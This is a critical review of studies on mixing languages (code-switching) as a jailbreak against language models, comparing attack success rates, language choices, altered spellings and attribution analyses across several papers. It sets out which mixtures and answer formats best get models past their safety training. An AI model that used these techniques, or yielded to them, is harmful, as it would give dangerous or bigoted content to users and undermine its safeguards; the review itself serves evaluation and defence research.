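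Claude's one published answer is also odd. Given the request about a severe injury, it declined to act as "an unconstrained AI system", which nobody had asked it to do. A model might respond this way to a typical role-play jailbreak, so perhaps the strange text alone was enough to trigger a refusal, though one answer can't establish this. Yoo and colleagues could have tested the contamination explanation directly by mixing languages in a set of requests that Anthropic had not collected, such as AdvBench, but they did not.

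### The number and choice of languages

To test whether more languages make a stronger attack, Yoo and colleagues had GPT-4o mix each request using every set of two, four, six, eight or ten languages. There are 511 such sets, which gives 160,965 prompts for the 315 requests. Attack success rose with the number of languages on both models tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, and was highest with all ten.

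The design is fairly good because each language appears equally often across all the sets of a given size, so the trend should not depend on which languages were in the mix. The paper plots the results without printing the values, so it is hard to tell how much the extra languages added. The sample size is also uncertain. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) give it as 16,000 in the abstract of *CSRT*, a version of the paper under another title, but that is a tenth of the total in the main text. The smaller figure may be a mistake, or the models may have answered only some of the prompts.

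Yoo and colleagues also report that prompts in two languages worked better than prompts in one, and infer that bilingual people could easily get harmful answers through ordinary code-switching. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because only 9 of the 45 language pairs include English and most of the others, such as Thai with Swahili, are combinations that very few people mix. The paper has no separate results for the pairs people commonly mix. GPT-4o wrote the sentences, and the researchers did not check whether a bilingual speaker would produce them.

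To measure the effect of resource level, "Code-Switching Red-Teaming" used the sets of six languages. It gave English a weight of 0, each high-resource language 1, each medium-resource language 2 and each low-resource language 3, then added up the weights in each set. The totals range from 7, for English with the three high-resource languages and two medium-resource ones, to 15, for the three medium-resource and three low-resource languages. Attack success rose with the total.

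The rise on this scale could come from adding low-resource languages, from removing English, or from both, because every set with a total of 7 or 8 includes English and no set with a total of 14 or 15 does. Totals from 9 to 13 can occur with or without English, so comparing sets with the same total would help to separate the two causes. Yoo and colleagues had the data for this comparison but do not report it.

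### Machine translation and larger models

MultiJail's human translations are expensive to produce, so Yoo and colleagues also gave a language model only the English request and had it translate the request into the other nine languages before mixing them. Average attack success fell from 30.4% to 26.2%, almost exactly the rate for human-translated Javanese, but was still well above the English rate of 14.2%. The paper emphasises the comparison with English.

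Comprehension, however, rose from 74% to 85%, and refusals rose from 54% to 62%. GPT-4o's comprehension rose by 20 points. So the models understood the automated prompts better and gave fewer harmful answers to them. This is consistent with mismatched generalization, because a clearer prompt is easier to answer but also easier to recognise as harmful, and recognition seems to have mattered more here.

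Yoo and colleagues' explanation is that machine translation uses formal, direct words, while the human translators used slang and indirect expressions that safety training covers less well. If this plausible explanation is right, some of the original prompts' success came from the translators' wording rather than the mixing of languages. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of translation, because only the automated version's instructions asked for a change of language at every token.

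Within each of the three open families (Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Mistral's models), attack success fell as models got larger, while refusals and comprehension rose. Yoo and colleagues call this a scaling law, which is a strong term for a trend across only two or three models per family. They give no English or Javanese results for the larger models, so it is unclear whether mixing languages lost some of its advantage on them or they were safer in every language.

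## Mixed languages in both question and answer: Multilingual Blending, 2024–25

Yoo and colleagues mixed languages only in the question. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Blending*, also told the model to answer in the same mixture. They report attack success rates of up to 67.23% on GPT-3.5 and 40.34% on GPT-4o, far higher than with any single language they tried. They also tested three of the mixtures while letting GPT-4o answer in English, and more than half of the effect disappeared.

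"Multilingual Blending" uses 120 requests from MultiJail, AdvBench and a collection of jailbreak prompts posted online, with 20 in each of six categories, including hate speech, malware and misinformation. It excludes requests that a model could answer helpfully without doing harm, which avoids some of the ambiguity in the CSRT results.

### Building a prompt one word at a time

A program translated each word of a request separately into a language picked at random from a chosen set. The study drew its sets from 55 languages. With a set of Dutch, French and German, "Where is the nearest bakery?" might become "Waar est die nächste boulangerie?"

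Translating words in isolation can introduce errors. In one published prompt, the English article "a" became "-en", the Danish noun ending that means "the". To catch prompts that had lost their meaning, Song and colleagues translated each mixture back into English with Google Translate. They then compared the result with the original using an embedding model, which represents sentences as lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers. They tested only mixtures with a similarity above 0.9.

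This filter improves on CSRT, which had none, but a translation can keep nearly all of a sentence's words and still change its meaning. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) gives an example from ordinary machine translation into Latvian. A question about taking advantage of marginalised groups became one about using those groups' advantages, and GPT-4o replied with advice on hiring a diverse workforce. An embedding model could easily rate those two questions as similar.

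The filter also limited the experiment to six languages, because valid mixtures of more languages took too long to find. Some requests may never have passed the filter, since the percentages are consistent with a total of 117 answers for Vietnamese with Thai but 111 for a six-language mixture built on the same pair.

### From two languages to six

Song and colleagues measured success as the share of answers that Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, flagged as unsafe after translation into English. These are some of the rates:

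| Languages | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.67% | 0.00% |
| Chinese | 2.50% | 3.33% |
| Vietnamese | 7.50% | 2.53% |
| Greek | 14.41% | 5.83% |
| Irish | 15.84% | 4.17% |
| English, Chinese | 30.00% | 4.17% |
| Vietnamese, Thai | 60.68% | 23.08% |
| Vietnamese, Finnish, Korean, Hebrew | 67.23% | 31.93% |
| Thai, Danish, Hungarian, Arabic | 57.14% | 40.34% |

English with Chinese is the only pair in the table that large numbers of people mix in daily life. On GPT-4o, the mixture succeeded with five of 120 requests, compared with four for Chinese alone. On the older GPT-3.5, it succeeded with 36, compared with three for Chinese alone.

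To see whether more languages help, Song and colleagues started with three pairs and added one language at a time. GPT-4o's rates were:

| Starting pair, then languages added | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, French; German, Italian, Russian, Spanish | 12.50% | 20.83% | 18.33% | 24.17% | 20.33% |
| English, Chinese; Portuguese, Japanese, French, Luxembourgish | 4.17% | 6.67% | 12.50% | 9.17% | 6.81% |
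| Vietnamese, Thai; Hungarian, Finnish, Danish, Estonian | 23.08% | 26.96% | 24.14% | 19.64% | 20.72% |

Multilingual Blending concludes that mixing about four languages works best as a jailbreak, and it uses four in the rest of the study. With fewer, the models still refused some requests, and with more than five, GPT-3.5 sometimes translated the question instead of answering it.

The evidence for a peak at four languages is weak. The three series peak at five, four and three languages. On average, the rate rises from 13% for pairs to 18% for three or four languages, then falls to 16% for six. GPT-3.5's averages stay between 44% and 48%. Two mixtures appear twice in the paper with rates that differ by 2 to 4 points, so small differences mean little. Yoo and colleagues found that success was still rising at ten languages.

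Which languages are mixed matters far more than how many. The three pairs alone range from 4% to 23% on GPT-4o. Across all the paper's tables, the seven mixtures that include English average 8.2% on that model, and the other 43 results average 23.6%. English mostly appears with its close relatives or other high-resource languages, so English itself may not explain the difference. Still, the result fits the idea that some plain English words help a model detect a request it should refuse.

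### How much of the effect belongs to the question

In an appendix, Song and colleagues separated the mixed question from the mixed answer. They used three sets of four languages: Dutch, Danish, Italian and Russian; Danish, Portuguese, Spanish and Lithuanian; and Frisian, Portuguese, Czech and Belarusian. The ranges below cover the three sets, with the plain English result added for comparison:

| Question | Answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
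|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 1.67% | 0.00% |
| English | Mixed | 21.01–24.58% | 0.00% |
| Mixed | English | 33.70–38.98% | 10.00–15.97% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 49.50–57.46% | 27.12–31.09% |

On GPT-4o, jailbreaks succeed an average of 13.2% of the time when only the question mixes languages, and 29.7% when both the question and the answer do. Mixing the question alone therefore accounts for about 44% of the effect. Asking for a mixed-language answer to an English question never worked, so the rest of the effect comes from mixing both together.

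For GPT-3.5, by contrast, mixing languages in the question added about 35 points compared with plain English, mixing them in the answer added 21, and doing both added 52, which is nearly the sum of the two separate effects.

One plausible reason is that an ordinary English refusal breaks the instruction to answer in a mixture of languages. Following the format would then conflict with refusing, an example of what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. GPT-4o resisted the pressure to answer when the request was in plain English, but did worse when the request was also harder to recognise.

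GPT-4o's comparable range for studies that mix only the prompt is 10% to 16%, well below the headline 40.34%. Song and colleagues did not test mixing the question and mixing the answer separately for the Thai, Danish, Hungarian and Arabic combination that produced the headline figure. If the question accounted for the same share of that figure, mixing the prompt alone would have given about 18%.

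Even the lower range is above 5.83%, GPT-4o's highest rate for any of the 12 single languages. This is decent evidence that these prompts had an effect beyond that of translation alone, but the cause might be broken grammar rather than the mixing. A word-for-word translation into Danish would be nearly as ungrammatical as the mixtures while using only one language. Comparing it with a normal Danish translation and with a mixture would separate the two causes, but the study did not test word-for-word translations.

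Song and colleagues also tested five open models on three mixtures each. Mixtral 8x7B's rate rose from 3.33% in English to between 33.33% and 42.37%, and Llama 3 70B's rose from 5.83% to between 15.00% and 27.73%. Llama 3 8B reached only 11.76% to 14.17%, up from 1.67%. It could not write mixed answers and replied in English, so it was effectively tested on mixed questions with English answers, and its rates are close to GPT-4o's in that condition.

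### Checking the language labels

The paper also claims that success depends on how much training text exists for the languages, how they build words, and which family they belong to. Testing those claims requires correct labels for all three properties, and many of the paper's labels are wrong.

Song and colleagues classify languages by resource level using the thresholds in *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023). These thresholds match those of Deng and colleagues, except that they add an "extremely low" level for languages that make up less than 0.01% of Common Crawl.

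"Multilingual Blending" sorts languages into three traditional types by morphology, or how they build words. Isolating languages, such as Chinese and Vietnamese, barely change the form of their words. Agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, add a series of endings that each carry one meaning, as in "evlerinizden" ("from your houses"), where "-ler-" marks the plural and "-den" means "from". Fusional languages, such as Spanish, combine several meanings in one ending, as in "comí" ("I ate"), where "-í" marks person, number and past tense.

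The table compares some of the paper's labels with standard classifications. The percentages are Common Crawl shares from *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues, 2024).

| Language | Label in *Multilingual Blending* | Standard classification |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | Extremely low-resource, agglutinative | High-resource (1.68%), fusional |
| Romanian | Extremely low-resource, isolating | Medium-resource (0.52%), fusional |
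| Swedish | Extremely low-resource | Medium-resource (0.63%) |
| Greek | Low-resource | Medium-resource (0.55%) |
| Latvian | Low-resource, isolating, Slavic | Medium-resource (0.12%), fusional, Baltic |
| Lithuanian | High-resource, Slavic | Medium-resource (0.16%), Baltic |
| Bulgarian | Agglutinative | Fusional |
| Finnish | Fusional | Agglutinative |

The paper also mislabels Luxembourgish as high-resource. The language has about 400,000 speakers, and *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats it as low-resource. Some labels also contradict each other. The paper's text gives Finnish as an example of an agglutinative language, and its list labels Croatian agglutinative but Bosnian and Serbian fusional, although speakers of the three understand one another easily. These labels first appeared in the 2024 preprint and remain in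 the published version.

**Resource level.** The claim holds for single languages. After correcting the labels, GPT-4o's average rate is 1.8% for the five high-resource languages, 3.8% for the five medium ones and 5.0% for Filipino and Irish. GPT-3.5's averages for the same groups are 4.9%, 10.7% and 14.2%. The differences between adjacent groups on GPT-4o amount to only one or two requests, but *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* also found that GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 accepted significantly more harmful requests in languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl. It found no significant relationship for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1 405B.

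The evidence that scarce training text matters in mixtures is mostly unreliable, because several language sets don't match their intended resource levels. One of the three "extremely low-resource" sets contains Swedish and Ukrainian, and another contains Slovak, all medium-resource languages. A set meant to have one language from each level (Italian, Danish, Indonesian and Swedish) has one high-resource language and three medium-resource ones. The best remaining comparison is between a set of Nepali, Urdu, Kurdish and Punjabi, which scored 34.17% on GPT-4o, and two sets of only high-resource languages, which scored 20.00% and 13.45%. That gap is too large to be chance, but Nepali, Urdu and Punjabi normally use three different scripts, while both high-resource sets use only the Latin alphabet. The difference in scripts could therefore explain the gap as well as scarce training text could.

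**Morphology.** Song and colleagues report that language sets combining different morphological types succeed more often. On GPT-4o, their nine single-type sets have an average success rate of 24.0%, and their three mixed-type sets average 35.2%. But under standard classifications, at least seven of the nine single-type sets are also mixed. For example, the "agglutinative" set of Bulgarian, Catalan, Croatian and Hungarian contains three fusional languages. The other two single-type sets are fusional only if Estonian is counted as fusional, which is a borderline case.

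Conversely, one of the mixed-type sets (Corsican, Czech, Bulgarian and Afrikaans), which scored 33.33%, is entirely fusional once Corsican and Bulgarian are labelled correctly. The experiment therefore compares two collections of mostly mixed sets and does not support the claim about morphology.

Song and colleagues' preprint said that languages outside the Indo-European family, "such as Irish, Greek, and Korean", had higher success rates. Irish and Greek are both Indo-European. Korean is not, but its rate on GPT-4o was only 1.67%. When the 12 single languages are classified correctly, the Indo-European ones have the higher average success rate on both models. The published version omits the sentence about language families.

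The published claim is about the Germanic, Romance and Slavic branches of Indo-European. On GPT-4o, seven language sets that each came from a single branch scored between 8.33% and 17.95%, and three sets that combined branches scored between 27.12% and 31.09%. Two of the sets labelled Slavic include Lithuanian, which is not a Slavic language, but the result holds without them because removing them only raises the single-branch average from 11.5% to 11.6%.

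Song and colleagues' explanation is also reasonable. Related languages share vocabulary and grammar, so a mixture of them stays closer to an ordinary sentence. For example, "water" is the same word in English and Dutch, and the German "Wasser" is only slightly different.

How far the result extends is less clear. A mixture of Lithuanian, Russian, Dutch and Portuguese, which the paper used to test resource level, crosses several branches but scored only 16.67%. English, Chinese and Portuguese come from two unrelated families but scored 6.67%. The safest reading is that, among European languages other than English, mixtures from a single branch usually scored lower than mixtures from several.

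### What first-word uncertainty measures

Song and colleagues also looked for signs that mixed prompts confuse the models. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. They measured how spread out those probabilities were for the first token of the answer, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of token x, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose a model gives one opening word a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. With natural logarithms, the entropy is −(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01), or about 0.06. If four words each have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39.

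Average entropy was higher for mixed languages than for single ones:

| Type of answer | Single language | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as safe | 0.11–0.70 | 1.12–1.42 |
| Classified as unsafe | 0.81–2.02 | 1.45–1.63 |

Song and colleagues take the higher values as a sign of lower confidence and a greater risk of confusion. They also mention that a model writing in several languages has more words to choose from, and this simpler explanation could account for most of the difference. Even when an answer is certain to begin with a word for "first", that word could be "eerst" in Dutch, "først" in Danish, "prima" in Italian or "сначала" in Russian. If all four are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39, near the top of the range for safe mixed answers.

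Unsafe answers may have higher entropy than safe ones simply because the model is answering rather than refusing. Refusals tend to start with one of a few stock phrases, while real answers can start in many ways.

Some of the single-language averages are also based on very few answers. The highest value, 2.02, is for unsafe answers in Japanese on GPT-4o, where the success rate of 0.83% means there was only one such answer. The summary figures in the text are doubtful too. According to the paper, mixing raised entropy by 120% for safe answers and 52% for unsafe ones, but simple averages of the published values give about 196% and 29%.

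A better test would measure entropy for harmless questions with the same instruction to answer in a mix of languages. If entropy were just as high, the answer format would explain the result. The English questions with mixed-language answers could have provided a similar test, but the paper reports no entropies for them.

### Toxicity scores on translated answers

Perspective API estimates how likely a reader is to see a quality such as toxicity, insult or threat in a text. Song and colleagues used ten of these qualities and counted an answer as unsafe if any of them scored above 0.3. This is a low threshold, since a toxicity score of 0.5 means that about five readers in ten would call the text toxic. One of the ten qualities is flirtation, which has little to do with most of the requests.

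The classifier measures tone, but the harm in many answers lies in their content. Clear, polite instructions for writing malware could score low on all ten qualities, while a vague answer about violence could score high. The paper's opening illustration includes an answer, marked as unsafe, that recommends fake profiles and fake reviews in the neutral language of a marketing plan. It is hard to see which of the ten qualities this answer would score high on. The paper does not report success rates for each category, which would have shown whether the classifier was more likely to flag hate speech than malware.

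Translation adds its own errors. In one published example, the translator turned Dutch and Danish words that together mean "because that will" into "want to get vile". The model never wrote "vile", and a toxicity classifier is sensitive to such words. In another answer, the Chinese for "then" became "however". Translation can also blur specific instructions, which would matter to a judge assessing whether an answer was usable.

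In another of the preprint's examples, the answer is relevant to the request but far from harmful. Asked for instructions on making an explosive, GPT-3.5 described filling a bottle with baking soda and a balloon with vinegar, the start of a classroom demonstration in which the gas inflates the balloon. The preprint gives no scores for this example, so it may not have counted as a success. But the answer repeats the request's alarming words, and a classifier that responds to tone could well flag it.

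The classifier seems to have rarely flagged plain refusals by mistake. GPT-4o gave about 350 answers to English questions when instructed to mix languages, and the classifier flagged none of them after translation. Its errors are therefore more likely to be in answers that engaged with the request, and they could be false positives or false negatives.

Another problem is that the success rate counts confused answers as safe. Cohere Labs Community's *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes models that answered in the wrong language, treated the prompt as a translation exercise or wrote incoherent text. Song and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 sometimes treated prompts as translation exercises, but they did not count these cases. They also did not report refusal rates or a comprehension test.

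When questions were mixed-language but answers were in English, the classifier scored the model's own words instead of a translation. The rates of 10% to 16% on GPT-4o in this condition are therefore the most trustworthy of the mixed-language results, although the classifier still judged answers by their tone. Song and colleagues have released their code and results, so other researchers could rescore the answers based on whether they contain harmful information someone could use.

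## Hindi–English and other mixtures people really use: two studies from 2025

Many people in India write Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, every day. "Kal office late aaunga, traffic bahut hai" ("I'll be late to the office tomorrow, there's a lot of traffic") is an ordinary text message. Few people would write most of the mixtures in the CSRT and Multilingual Blending studies. If ordinary Hinglish makes a model's safety training less effective, a bilingual attacker needs no translation tool or technical skill.

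The failure would also affect people who mean no harm. *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models* (Jamil and Rafi, 2026) tested seven models on messages in English, mixed Urdu and English, and Urdu written in Latin letters. The models detected safety risks less reliably in the mixed and the Urdu messages. They did worst on passive suicidal ideation, a wish to be dead without a plan to act on it. People who mix languages may also get less useful answers to harmless questions. *Competence Collapse in Code-Mixed Generation* (Yadav, 2026) found that the quality of instructions fell by about 11% across nine models when the prompts were in Hinglish.

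Models understand everyday language mixtures fairly well, though. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* compared nine open models on the same factual questions in English, in Indian languages and in mixtures. Accuracy was up to about 50 points lower in an Indian language alone than in English, but on the mixtures it was within about 5 points of English. If safety training has largely missed such mixtures, they would be promising jailbreaks because of mismatched generalization.

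### Hindi–English, with and without altered spelling

Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Haet Bhasha aur Diskrimineshun*, tested whether Hindi–English prompts work as jailbreaks. They drew 460 harmful questions from three published sets, 20 from each of 23 categories, and reworded them as hypothetical scenarios. They used three versions of each scenario: one in English, one partly in Hindi written in Latin letters, and one that also altered the spelling of sensitive words. They did much of this work by hand because automatic conversion gave poor results. Their English example has the same hypothetical framing as the mixed ones, so the framing probably doesn't explain the differences between versions.

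The models were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B, Google's Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B. Aswal and Jaiswal ran every prompt at six settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and averaged the results. GPT-4o mini judged whether each attack succeeded. It also judged relevance, the share of non-refusing answers that addressed the request. These are the results when they sent the prompts without any further jailbreak:

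| Model | Success, English | Success, mixed | Success, mixed with altered spelling | Relevance, English | Relevance, mixed | Relevance, mixed with altered spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 34% | 63% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% | 65% | 55% | 98% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 74% | 68% | 99% | 94% | 74% |

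Mixing alone added 15 points on GPT-4o mini, 28 on Llama, 41 on Gemma and 6 on Mistral, an average of 22.5. Altering the spelling added another 25 points on GPT-4o mini and 29 on Llama, but lowered the rate by 10 points on Gemma and 6 on Mistral. Gemma and Mistral seem to have processed the altered words poorly, since their answers also became much less relevant.

The abstract reports far higher figures, a 99% success rate and 100% relevance for text, and attributes both to the prompts with altered spelling. The overall results don't support attributing these figures to mixing or spelling. The highest success rate with altered spelling is 98%, for Gemma when the prompt also included a role-play jailbreak, but plain English reached 99% with the same jailbreak. Only 27% of Gemma's non-refusing answers to the altered prompts were relevant in that condition. The 100% relevance comes from GPT-4o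 mini under two other role-play jailbreaks, where the attack succeeded 0% and 4% of the time. The 99% may be a result for one of the three question sets, but even then it would be weak evidence of what the language contributed.

In Aswal and Jaiswal's tests of four role-play jailbreaks, mixing languages raised the success rate by only about 1 point on average. Gemma and Mistral already gave harmful answers to 80% to 99% of the English prompts that used these jailbreaks, which left little room for an increase. Llama refused most of the prompts, English or mixed, probably because it recognised the role-play. Only GPT-4o mini showed large increases, of 12 and 19 points under two of the four jailbreaks. Against Llama, Hinglish prompts without role-play succeeded 34% of the time, more often than any of the role-play jailbreaks.

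The study includes no prompts written entirely in Hindi, so the average gain of 22.5 points could come from the Hindi rather than the mixing. If Hindi alone accounted for the same share of the gain as Javanese did in CSRT, mixing would have added only about 6 points. Writing the Hindi in Latin script could also have contributed to the gain. Testing all-Hindi prompts in both Latin and Devanagari script would have separated these effects.

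Aswal and Jaiswal also asked GPT-4o mini to generate images from 100 harmful prompts. The success rate was 20% in English, 29% with mixing and 65% with altered spelling. Adding an instruction to skip safety filtering raised those rates to 35%, 45% and 78%, and the abstract's headline figure for images is the 78%. Mixing alone added only 9 or 10 points, which could be chance with 100 prompts, while altering the spelling added another 33 to 36.

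They attribute the spelling effect to the way an altered word breaks into different tokens, which no longer trigger a refusal even though the model can still work out what the word means. In an analysis of Llama 3 8B, those tokens contributed less to a refusal than the normally spelled words.

This does not explain why mixing works without altered spelling. In the mixed version of their example, the words "hate" and "speech" stayed in English and still pushed Llama strongly towards refusing. Mixing alone had raised Llama's rate from 6% to 34%, but Aswal and Jaiswal infer that ordinary mixing may not be enough to get past the safety training. They could hardly have found out why mixing works from this analysis, because it used only prompts whose mixed version succeeded at most a third of the time and whose altered version succeeded at least half the time. The altered version of the example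 also replaces the English word "discrimination" with a Hindi word for it, so it changes the language as well as the spelling.

### Ten languages mixed with English

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, tested English mixed with Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. The non-English language was the matrix language and made up about 60% of each sentence. "Mi manager canceló el meeting del Friday" ("my manager cancelled Friday's meeting") has roughly those proportions.

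They generated the sentences using Myers-Scotton's rules for where embedded words can go, so the sentences should be more natural than CSRT's ten-language ones. However, the mixed version of one harmless question, about tourism in Japan, is mistakenly in Hindi and English instead of Japanese and English.

The study has 814 general questions, on topics such as corruption, extremism and violence, and about 300 culture-specific ones, on matters such as caste discrimination. Many of the published examples ask the model to agree with a prejudice, so a harmful answer is often a bigoted one rather than a set of dangerous instructions. GPT-4o labelled each answer harmful or not. These are the average attack success rates:

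| Model | General, English | General, mixed | Culture-specific, English | Culture-specific, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4B | 9.19% | 67.58% | 36.63% | 68.73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.84% | 49.08% | 74.79% | 84.08% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.24% | 72.07% | 74.16% | 84.66% |

On the general questions, mixing added 58 points for Phi, 21 for Llama and 54 for Mistral. CSRT's average gain was 16 points. But all three models are small and open, and Banerjee and colleagues tested no commercial ones.

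On Mistral 7B, Banerjee and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 19% with English prompts to 73% with mixed Hindi–English ones, while Aswal and Jaiswal report a rise from 68% to 74%. The rates for mixed prompts are nearly the same, but those for English prompts differ widely. Aswal and Jaiswal's hypothetical scenarios may already have weakened Mistral's refusals in English, and the studies also used different questions and judges. Whatever the reason, mixing languages cannot raise the success rate much when the model already answers most of the English prompts.

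Banerjee and colleagues also left out the single-language baseline. They compared a sentence that was 60% Bengali with one in English, but not with one wholly in Bengali. The mixed questions also had mixed answers while the English questions had English ones, a difference that mattered a good deal in Multilingual Blending.

Averaged over the three models, German had the largest rise on the general questions, at 56 points, although it is the closest relative of English among the ten languages. Korean had the smallest, at 35, and Chinese the next smallest, at 36. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that languages distant from English showed some of the largest changes, but these averages show the opposite pattern, if any.

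The evidence that culturally grounded prompts magnify the effect is also less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. Models answered culture-specific questions harmfully more often than general ones, but mixing raised the harmful rate less on them, by 32 percentage points for Phi, 9 for Llama and about 10 for Mistral. Llama and Mistral already answered about three quarters of the culture-specific questions harmfully in English, which left little room for an increase, so it is fairer to compare the share of safe English answers that mixing removed. On Phi, the net loss was 64% for general questions and 51% for culture-specific ones, and on Mistral it was 66% and 41%. Only Llama lost a larger share on the culture-specific questions, 37% compared with 29%. The high rates of harmful answers in English, without any mixing, may be more worrying than the effect of mixing.

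Native speakers checked some of GPT-4o's labels for the Hindi and Bengali mixtures and disagreed with 16.7% and 20.0% of them, respectively. Errors of that size could not produce a rise of 50 points, but they could matter for Llama's 9-point rise on culture-specific questions. The check did not cover English answers, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o was stricter with mixed ones. The mixed rates may also be based on a different number of answers than the English rates. On the general questions, every English rate corresponds to a whole number of harmful answers out of 74 per language, but most of the mixed rates do not, and the paper does not explain why.

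Labeling answers only as harmful or harmless also doesn't show whether a model understood the prompt. Cohere Labs Community found that Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model, gave confused answers to around 30% of harmful mixed-language prompts. A judge using only those two labels would have rated the model 96% safe, although it refused only 66% of the time. Answers counted as harmful can also be confused. In one published answer, Mistral explained "vandalizing and damaging" with Hindi words that include "vikasit karna", which means "to develop".

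### Measuring which words influenced the answer

Banerjee and colleagues think mixing languages works as a jailbreak because it makes the model rely less on the words that signal harm. They tested this with attribution, which estimates how much each word of a prompt influenced the answer.

They began with integrated gradients, a standard attribution method. It starts from a neutral input, moves towards the real prompt in small steps, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way. They then ranked the words in each prompt by influence and gave each word a score of one divided by its rank:

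RI(w; x) = 1 / rank of w in prompt x

The most influential word scores 1, the second scores 0.5 and the tenth 0.1. Using ranks makes it possible to compare prompts of different lengths. They did the same for the mixed version of the prompt, x′, matched each English word w with its counterpart w′, and subtracted:

ΔRI(w) = RI(w; x) − RI(w′; x′)

A positive result means the word lost influence when the languages were mixed. If "umbrella" is the most influential word in an English question and "paraguas" is fourth in the Spanish–English version, the drift is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A fall from fifth place to twentieth gives only 0.15, so the measure mostly reflects changes among the top few words.

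Banerjee and colleagues applied this to three groups of prompts. The harmful words lost a lot of influence when the English answer was safe and the mixed answer harmful, but their influence changed little when both answers were harmful or both were safe. The results are shown as word clouds, in which larger words lost more influence, so the size of the average change is hard to judge.

In one Hindi–English example, the attribution score of the word for damage, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 in English to 0.33 in the mixture, while the score of the neutral word "sites" stayed at about 0.5. The score of "immigrants" fell from 0.87 to 0.41 even though the word was in English both times, so translating a word can't be the only reason its score drops.

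### Whether the shift causes the failure

These results don't establish that the shift in attribution causes the harmful answers, because attribution depends on the output as well as the prompt. In the group where influence fell, the model had refused or deflected the English prompt and answered the mixed one. A refusal depends on the words that make a request objectionable, while an answer also draws on the rest of the question. The harmful words could therefore lose influence because the model answered, whatever led it to do so. In the other two groups, the model gave the same kind of response to both prompts, so influence should change little under this explanation too.

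Aswal and Jaiswal avoid this problem by measuring how much each version of a prompt contributed to a safe response. On that measure, the harmful English words in their mixed example kept their influence. This is only weak evidence against the attribution explanation, because they had selected prompts on which mixing alone mostly failed.

A better test is to change particular words and see what happens to the answers. Banerjee and colleagues took English questions, translated only the most toxic words and asked for a mixed-language answer. They ranked toxicity by how much a classifier's score for the question fell when they removed each word. These are Mistral's attack success rates for two of the ten languages:

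| Question | Answer | Bengali | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 20% | 19% |
| English, with the most toxic word translated | Mixed | 28% | 51% |
| English, with the two most toxic words translated | Mixed | 18% | 39% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 64% | 76% |

Translating the harmful words produced almost none of the effect in Bengali, which suggests that disguising those words is not enough in that language. In Spanish, translating one word produced over half of the effect, though some of that may be due to the request for a mixed answer. The table doesn't show how much, because it has no row for unchanged English questions with mixed answers.

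Translating less toxic words worked better than translating the most toxic ones. When Banerjee and colleagues left the most toxic words in English and translated words of low to moderate toxicity, the average rate over the ten languages was about 64% to 65%, compared with 72% for fully mixed questions. They conclude that the context around the harmful words matters more than the words themselves.

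That result fits poorly with the idea that the model fails because it no longer recognises the harmful words, since those words were still in English. It could fit a looser version, in which foreign context reduces the influence of a harmful word that the model can still read. Measuring attribution on these partly translated prompts, with the same refusal as the output each time, would help test this. If the harmful words kept their influence and the model still answered harmfully, that would be strong evidence against the attribution explanation.

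Another possibility is that models represent mixed sentences differently as a whole. In *Neither Here Nor There*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues found that encoders, which represent text rather than generate it, connect Hindi–English text only loosely to either Hindi or English. Safety training in one language might then transfer poorly to the mixture, even if every word keeps its influence. However, chat models may behave differently from encoders. Other researchers look for the cause in the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations that separates requests it refuses from those it answers.

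Banerjee and colleagues propose translating selected high-risk words as a lightweight way to keep the model behaving safely. They base this on the low rates after translating the most toxic words. But those prompts started out in English, so the low rates do not show that translating a few words would make a mixed prompt safe. Translating one word into Spanish raised Mistral's rate from 19% on the original English questions to 51%.

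Translating the whole message into English before the model reads it would be more direct. It could work even if the attribution explanation is wrong, because it removes the mixture altogether. At best, though, the model would behave as it does in English, which would mean a fall from 68% to 9% for Phi on the general questions, but only from 84% to 75% for Llama on the culture-specific ones.

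## Switching only the harmful words: the Minionese benchmark, 2026

In the mixtures that Banerjee and colleagues tested, English made up only about 40% of each sentence. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) instead kept most of each request in English and translated only the words that made it harmful. They also examined the models' internal activations to explain why requests in low-resource languages get past safety training.

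The Minionese benchmark uses 385 requests from AdvBench. GPT-5.4 wrote a harmless twin for each one, replacing the harmful phrases but keeping the structure and length. In the code-switched prompts, only the stretch of words that differs between the twins is translated. For example, "Explain how to repair a bicycle" and "Explain how to paint a bicycle" differ in one word, so the Spanish versions would be "Explain how to reparar a bicycle" and "Explain how to pintar a bicycle".

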